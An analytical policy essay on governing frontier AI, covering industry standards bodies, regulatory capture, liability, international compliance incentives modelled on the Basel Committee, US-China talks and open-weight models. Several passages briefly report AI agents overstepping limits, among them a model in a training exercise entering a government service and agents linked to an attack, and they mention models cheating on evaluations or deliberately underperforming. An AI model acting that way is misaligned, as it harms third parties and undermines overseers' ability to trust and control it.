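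Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that international banking and anti-money-laundering standards bodies worked because countries and companies that ignored them faced real consequences. Without such consequences, he says in TechCentral's article, a standard is "only a suggestion". The Standards Authority for Frontier AI currently has this weakness. It could gain some force without a new law if governments refused to buy models that its certified auditors had not approved, or if insurers charged the developers of those models more.

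### The danger of capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Capture can lead to lenient rules, but it can also lead to strict ones that favour the companies that help to write them. A test that costs $20 million is a small expense for Google but might keep a new competitor out of the market.

The Standards Authority would be especially exposed to both dangers, because its three founding developers would fund it and it would set the benchmarks that determine which models need testing. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are unlikely to be covered by the first round, and that some people in the industry fear the Authority will become a barrier to rivals who have no part in setting its standards. One person who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group that the same companies founded with Microsoft,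 doubted that another organisation would solve much. This person thought that companies and politicians sometimes set up new institutions to answer public concern.

Hassabis would also let his standards body choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, under federal oversight. Thomas would give that job to the government supervisor, because the body's existing members would gain from drawing the boundary in their own favour. Thomas's proposal is safer. He would start with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and have the supervisor replace it later with a capability test.

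#### Safeguards on the board

FINRA tries to limit capture by giving public governors more seats than industry governors, currently 12 to 10. If one public governor regularly sided with the industry, votes would be tied at 11 each, and if two did, the industry would win. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the gradual version of this problem "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift with them.

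Thomas would keep a majority of two or three independent governors and require each candidate to win a majority among both the industry governors and the independent ones. He expects this to produce people whom companies respect. This voting rule would also let the industry reject any independent governor it expected to be strict. A fairer rule would let industry governors comment on candidates but leave the vote to the independent members and the supervisor.

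His other safeguards are stronger. Every rule would need the supervisor's approval. The supervisor could also demand a new rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the organisation did not respond adequately. It could enforce the rules directly too. Industry governors would gain little by blocking a necessary rule, because the supervisor could write a stricter one.

The Council on Foreign Relations would also separate the funding. Industry would pay only for shared testing equipment and software, and other sources would pay for all the work of defining "safe" and "tested". This would protect the most sensitive decisions, but it needs a donor or legislature willing to pay every year.

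#### Capture by politicians

Thomas argues that a public agency would be less independent than critics of self-regulation often assume, because the US president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He expects the supervisor's attitude to follow the party in power. An administration could use a testing agency to punish a company it disliked or to spare one that had supported it. He would therefore rely on the organisation's board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board itself could remove them.

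This is the best argument for a self-regulatory organisation over an agency in the United States. It is weaker in countries where the law still protects regulators from dismissal. It is also limited because the same politically controlled supervisor would approve the organisation's rules and budget. Under either design, companies would need the procedural protections that Anthropic lacked in June.

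### Relying on competition and liability

Some people in the industry would rather have no special regulator. Jensen Huang argued in September that each company is responsible for deploying its own products safely and that the industry does not need a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’: King Charles Summons Big AI To The Palace* (2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, blamed the United States for "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models.

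The argument for this view is that companies already face two pressures. Customers can leave a developer whose models leak data or attack strangers, and a bank is a demanding customer because it answers to its own supervisors. People who are harmed can also sue. Courts judge what has already happened, so nobody has to predict which models will be dangerous. Developers, who know their models best, can choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, and new companies do not have to wait for official approval of their products.

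Liability would work fairly well for Model A. The banks know who supplies the model, when it failed and what the failure cost them. If the developer had to pay the full $50 million for a day-long outage, a duplicate service costing $7 million a year would be worth buying, since it prevents one such outage every two years. The main obstacle is that technology suppliers' contracts usually limit what they owe. Regulators could forbid such limits for services that payments or hospitals depend on.

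Liability works much less well for catastrophes than for smaller harms. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion releases a model that causes $500 billion of damage (invented figures). The victims could recover at most 4% of their losses, and the owners would lose no more than if the damage were $20 billion. Compulsory insurance would cover more of the losses, but insurers have little past experience for setting premiums. Victims might also be unable to prove which model an attacker had used or how much it had helped.

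Competition leaves a similar gap, because a customer who buys a coding tool has good reason to care whether it writes good code but much less reason to care whether criminals use it against a hospital in another country. Competition can even make matters worse, as Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge suggests. Hassabis, whose company is one of the competitors, writes that progress at the frontier is outpacing people's understanding of the technology.

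Huang seems to accept that private responsibility has a limit. Days after he made his argument, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that if laboratories cannot make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". Someone with evidence and the legal authority to act on it would have to decide that a laboratory had reached that point, and making such decisions is most of what a testing agency does.

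Regulation and liability also support each other. One of the principles launched at Buckingham Palace is that developers and the companies deploying their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A test result or an audit would help a court decide what a developer could have foreseen. But the law should not treat a passed test as a complete defence, because a developer that discovered a new danger after passing would then have less reason to fix it.

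## Agreeing on requirements across borders

A country's safety rules cover the developers that build or sell models there, but a model can also do harm from abroad. In June 2026, a model in an internal training exercise at OpenAI entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Controlling which models companies sell in Australia could not have prevented this, because the exercise took place inside an American company.

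Governments also worry that strict rules will drive developers away. This worry is stronger for some rules than for others. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that sells in the EU, so a company gains little by moving its offices abroad if it keeps its European customers. A rule that applies only where training takes place is much easier to escape, because the company can train its models elsewhere and still sell them in the same markets.

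Some requirements can work without an international agreement. If forty banks in one country use Model A, that country can make backups and six months' notice a condition of selling to banks. Such conditions cannot protect its hospitals from a hacking model that criminals obtained abroad. Common rules therefore matter most for dangerous capabilities. The main exception is when a foreign government orders a model withdrawn, as with Fable 5 in June 2026. Regulators outside the United States had no part in that decision.

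### A two-country example

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to enforce the same safety requirements on their developers. The table shows invented payoffs for one country, where higher is better, and the other country faces the same payoffs.

| | The other country complies | The other country does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| This country complies | 3 | 0 |
| This country does not comply | 4 | 1 |

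If both countries comply, each gets 3. A country that complies alone gets 0, because it pays for the safety work, loses business and can still be harmed by the other's models. The other country gets 4, because it gains that business and benefits from the first country's caution. In this prisoner's dilemma, not complying is better by 1 whatever the other country does, so both choose it and get 1 each.

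Now suppose that developers from a country that doesn't comply lose access to foreign markets, which costs that country 2.

| | The other country complies | The other country does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| This country complies | 3 | 0 |
| This country does not comply | 2 | −1 |

Complying is now better by 1 in both columns, so neither country has to trust the other. Any penalty above 1 would also make complying the better choice.

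### What the example leaves out

The penalty works only if other countries find out about the breach. If they discover it half the time, the expected penalty is 1, and a country does no better by complying than by cheating. If they discover it less often, the country does better by cheating. A very large training run is easier to detect than a skipped safety test, because the run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, while skipping a test leaves little for outsiders to see. Even OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

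The second table also includes the penalty when neither country complies, although neither would then have much reason to close its market. If only complying countries impose the penalty, the bottom row becomes 2 and 1. A country should then comply only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to comply. A group of countries with a large combined market may therefore have to commit to complying before the threat of exclusion persuades other countries.

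Countries also differ in market power. Suppose losing foreign customers lowers a small country's payoff by 2 but lowers the payoff of a country with a huge home market by only 0.5. The large country does better by not complying, getting 3.5 instead of 3 if the small one complies and 0.5 instead of 0 if it doesn't. If the rest of the world still enforces the penalty, the small country's best choice is to comply, which gives it 0 while the large country gets 3.5. The small country is then worse off than it was without the penalty, when neither country complied.

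A complying country may also be reluctant to carry out its threat to ban a model if the developer's government breaks the agreement. If the country's forty banks cannot screen payments without Model A, banning it would hurt those banks first. Tested backups would make the threat more credible and protect the banks from outages.

The 4 is the number most open to dispute, since it is right only if getting ahead brings a modest advantage. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes President Trump as telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI). A government that believed this might value a lone lead at 10, and the penalty would then have to exceed 7. Countries that deal with each other for many years can usually punish a breach later, but that threat would do little to deter a government that expects to win permanently.

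### The Basel Committee as a precedent

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In 1974 the West German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. Central bank governors from a group of large economies responded by setting up the Basel Committee, which later devised the score used to identify G-SIBs. Its members now come from 28 jurisdictions.

The committee has no legal power over any bank. Its members agree on minimum standards, and each country then writes them into its own rules. Many countries outside the committee have adopted the standards too.

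The first international agreement on bank capital shows how market access can lead countries to adopt a common standard. In the 1980s, American and British regulators wanted banks to hold more capital but feared that their own banks would lose business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones. In January 1987 they announced a joint standard and raised the prospect of applying it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan and the other members of the Basel Committee then negotiated a common standard, which the committee published in 1988. It required internationally active banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The penalty for staying out was credible because no large international bank could easily do without the American and British markets.

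Since 2012, experts from member countries have also reviewed one another's rules and published grades. In 2014 they graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and US rules "largely compliant". Nobody could fine the EU, and it kept some of the non-compliant rules for years.

Adoption has also been slow and uneven. The committee's final package of reforms after the 2008 crisis was due to take effect in January 2023. The EU applied most of it in January 2025, the UK postponed it until January 2027, and US regulators proposed a version in 2023 but did not complete it after banks objected. Countries can also limit which banks a standard covers. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was exempt from the US version of a Basel rule on holding enough cash and easily sold assets. The rule might not have saved the bank, but it would have given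 supervisors another warning.

An AI committee could copy this arrangement without waiting for a treaty. It would agree on minimum tests, leave each country to require them, and publish reviews of how well each national authority applied them. Besides comparing legal texts, reviewers could give every authority the same model with a hidden dangerous ability and report which authorities found it.

### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

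By 1988, bank supervisors had decades of records of how often loans went bad, whereas AI authorities have a few years of test results, many from tests that are already too easy for the newest models. Two governments could agree on a threshold for METR's time horizon and still disagree about whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it if they scored its cheating differently.

When data is poor, authorities should begin with simple standards and revise them often rather than wait. The Basel Committee's 8% capital requirement was partly the result of bargaining, and its first rules treated a loan to the safest company like a loan to a weak one. Banking regulators had time to improve those rules. They also had fourteen years between the committee's creation and its first capital standard, and AI authorities are unlikely to have that long.

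The difference in market access is harder to overcome. A bank with international customers needs to make payments in dollars, which usually pass through New York. An AI developer can do well in a large home market, and one that gives its model away needs no permission to reach users abroad. Governments also already restrict trade in AI for strategic reasons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, and that China opposed them. The more access a government has already cut off, the less it can withdraw if the other side breaks a safety agreement.

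Market access is still a strong incentive for developers that sell closed models abroad. An American company with large European sales has good reason to follow EU rules, even if the US government dislikes them. The same is true of Model A's developer if its forty banks are in another country. The threat of losing market access is weakest between the United States and China, where an agreement on dangerous capabilities would matter most.

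The countries that founded the Basel Committee were also mostly allies, and none saw bank capital ratios as a military matter. Military officials have reasons to keep the capabilities of their best AI systems secret. An AI agreement may therefore have to leave military systems to separate talks, even though the same model can have both civilian and military uses.

### What governments and developers have proposed

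#### The leaders' call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and lists 22 signatories representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission.

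The statement asks for three things:

- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

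The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement at its launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The statement is not binding, creates no UN agency and does not specify the thresholds, according to the Hindustan Times (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the statement.

Most leading developers are in countries that did not sign. In terms of the two-country example, the signatories could impose the penalty by restricting access to their markets, but they have few frontier developers of their own to restrain. The Commission's support matters most because it already enforces the AI Act, which applies to foreign developers. France's absence has a limited effect because the Act applies there anyway.

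Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the aim was to find practical common ground and "bring more countries along", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. A Basel-style committee would suit that aim, because it could start with willing members and let others adopt its standards later. A UN institution would have a better claim to speak for all countries, but would probably take longer to reach agreement.

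#### OpenAI's position

OpenAI also wants international standards, and in a September policy statement it promised to advocate compatible approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk and preserving human control. The promise also covers deciding when and how development should "slow or stop", even if that delays improvements to models. At about the time of the leaders' call, OpenAI published an article on safety standards that highlighted Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, called this encouraging.

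OpenAI is also working with a standards initiative called Appia. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the goal as making safety practices work across companies, countries and supply chains. For example, a developer could record a test once in a form that several regulators would accept.

OpenAI's promise goes further on slowing or stopping development than the leaders' call, which asks states only to meet when a model crosses a threshold. But promising to advocate a rule does not commit OpenAI to following it before it exists. A company that sells in many countries saves money when they all have the same requirements, so OpenAI's support for common tests is easy to believe. It is harder to infer from this how OpenAI would react to an order to stop.

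#### China and the United States

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presented it as a way to share AI more widely and to coordinate rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Governments that want affordable models may find this more attractive than a body concerned only with safety. China may also prefer an organisation it helped found over one that European leaders designed.

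President Xi Jinping told Trump at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This general support for safeguards does not commit China to letting foreign experts examine its models.

The US administration puts more weight on staying ahead. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. After the Shenzhen summit, however, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He rejected rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. These statements are compatible if he wants a few narrow agreements with China and no international regulator.

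Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls US laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The lead does help, because defenders with a stronger model can find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. But it doesn't prevent accidents at American companies, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

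#### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September. China's commerce ministry confirmed this on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except for two differences in wording. The White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China writes "AI", and it promises the next exchange "by" November, while China says "in" November.

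On 10 November Bessent gave more detail about what Washington wanted. He expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's public summary did not list this exchange. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after an alert.

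After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Without a text, nobody can tell whether a person must choose each target or only approve an operation that software has planned. The announcement shows that the leaders can discuss a sensitive subject, but it contains no rule specific enough for officials to check compliance.

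UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next dialogue. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a reporting threshold or a shared test. Trump and Xi may discuss the matter at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, they are expected to meet again.

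Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the United States and China can achieve together for now. He argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any agreement. He still thinks the talks can help each side understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

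### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If a regulator orders the developer to withdraw the model, the developer can remove only its original file, and a website in another country can still offer a copy. Regulators could also forbid local companies to run the model, which would stop banks from using it but not criminals.

Open-weight models also limit what countries can achieve by restricting closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If governments kept a dangerous closed model off the market, an open-weight model might match it about four months later. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so on that estimate an open-weight model of similar ability could appear in early January 2027.

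The true delay could be longer or shorter. Epoch AI's estimate covers general ability, and the gap in hacking ability may differ. Restricting a closed model may also widen the gap, because other developers can't train on its answers if they can't use it.

Four months can still be valuable if defenders use the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model can find 2,000 serious flaws in important software and engineers can repair 400 a month. If they can use the model during the restriction, they can repair 1,600 flaws before an open-weight rival appears. Without access, they may not know where most of the flaws are, and the delay achieves much less. Any agreement to restrict a model should therefore let defenders in other countries use it too, or only the developer's own country will have time to prepare.

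An agreement also has to cover open-weight models from the start. Several of the leading ones are Chinese, while the most capable American models are mostly closed. A rule that covered only closed models would therefore restrain American companies much more than Chinese ones. A ban on open-weight models would do the opposite, and would take away a benefit that China offers other countries. The ban would also deprive small companies and researchers of tools they can inspect and run cheaply. Excluding a developer from foreign markets would have little effect if it charges nothing for its model.

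The best time to act is just before the developer publishes the parameters. The developer could test the model with its safeguards removed, since users will be able to remove them. It could then offer the model through its own servers for sixty days, while it could still withdraw it, and publish the parameters only if no serious problem appeared. Some users would have to wait for a private copy, but this is a minor drawback if the test covers only models near the frontier. The arrangement would work only if every country with a developer near the frontier enforced it, because parameters published in one country can be copied anywhere.

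### What governments could agree on first

Governments are most likely to agree on measures that require little of them and that would still help if the other side did less than it promised. The table ranks six possible requirements by how soon agreement seems realistic.

| Requirement | What a country gives up | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Some secrecy about security failures | Victims often notice an attack themselves |
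| Using common test methods | Very little, if dangerous questions stay secret | Repeat the test |
| Warning other countries before ordering a model's withdrawal | Some freedom to act quickly | Foreign customers notice when they lose access |
| Accepting another country's test results | Control over who examines a model | Inspect the testers' records |
| Setting minimum security for model weights | Money and some secrecy about facilities | Inspect the facilities, which few countries would allow |
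| Blocking a release | Sales, and possibly a military advantage | Easy for public releases, hard for internal use |

#### Incident reports

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments must first require their own major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. The United States does not yet meet the first condition nationally, because California's law defines incidents narrowly, New York's has not taken effect, and Congress has not passed a federal law.

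The experts differ on what should trigger a report. Triolo suggests a report whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger is better for a warning system, because engineers can often establish within hours that an agent got in, while assessing the damage may take weeks. It would also cover OpenAI's entry into the Australian health service, which Chan's probably would not.

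A good trigger would not help if the developer did not know what its model had done. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese hospital and the company takes a week, as OpenAI did in July, to recognise the agents as its own. During that week, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that one country could misread a technical event as an attack. The channel should therefore also let a victim ask whether an agent belongs to a company in the other country, and require that country's government to question its developers within a day.

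#### Common tests

Governments can share testing methods without sharing the most sensitive material. For example, the United States and China could compare ways of detecting that a model is deliberately underperforming, while keeping their test questions about biological weapons secret. A shared method would also be useful to each country even if the other never adopted it.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* already gives developers a form for reporting how they identify and evaluate risks such as misuse and security weaknesses. OpenAI, for example, reports using scorecards at several stages of development and deployment. The framework is voluntary and relies on developers' own accounts, so it cannot replace testing, but regulators could add test results to the same form.

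Countries that trust one another could later accept each other's tests. If three countries each tested a model for 20 business days, one after another, the developer would wait 60 business days. Accepting a single evaluation would cut the wait to 20 and free the other two countries' examiners to test something else. But one careless tester could then let a dangerous model into all three markets. Each country should therefore keep the right to repeat a test, and peer reviewers should check the testers regularly.

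#### Blocking a release

Countries are least likely to agree to an international power to block models, because it would let foreign governments stop their most valuable products. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" rules out American agreement for now, and China would be unlikely to accept a body in which its rivals could outvote it. Even the standards body that Hassabis proposed, which would eventually block models, would keep them out of only the American market.

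A more realistic step in the leaders' call is to bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. They could share evidence and warn their hospitals and banks while the developer still restricted access. How much time they had would depend on what triggered the meeting. OpenAI's formal classification of Astra on 1 September would have given governments two days before the release began, while the August announcement that OpenAI could not rule out critical abilities would have given them 27.

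Each country could base its decision on the common test but keep its own power to block a model, so no government would have to accept a foreign veto. If the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia all refused a model that failed, the developer would lose many of its customers. This would put pressure on a company that sells a closed model, but it would not stop the company from using the model internally, or stop a developer outside the group from publishing an equally dangerous one for anyone to download.
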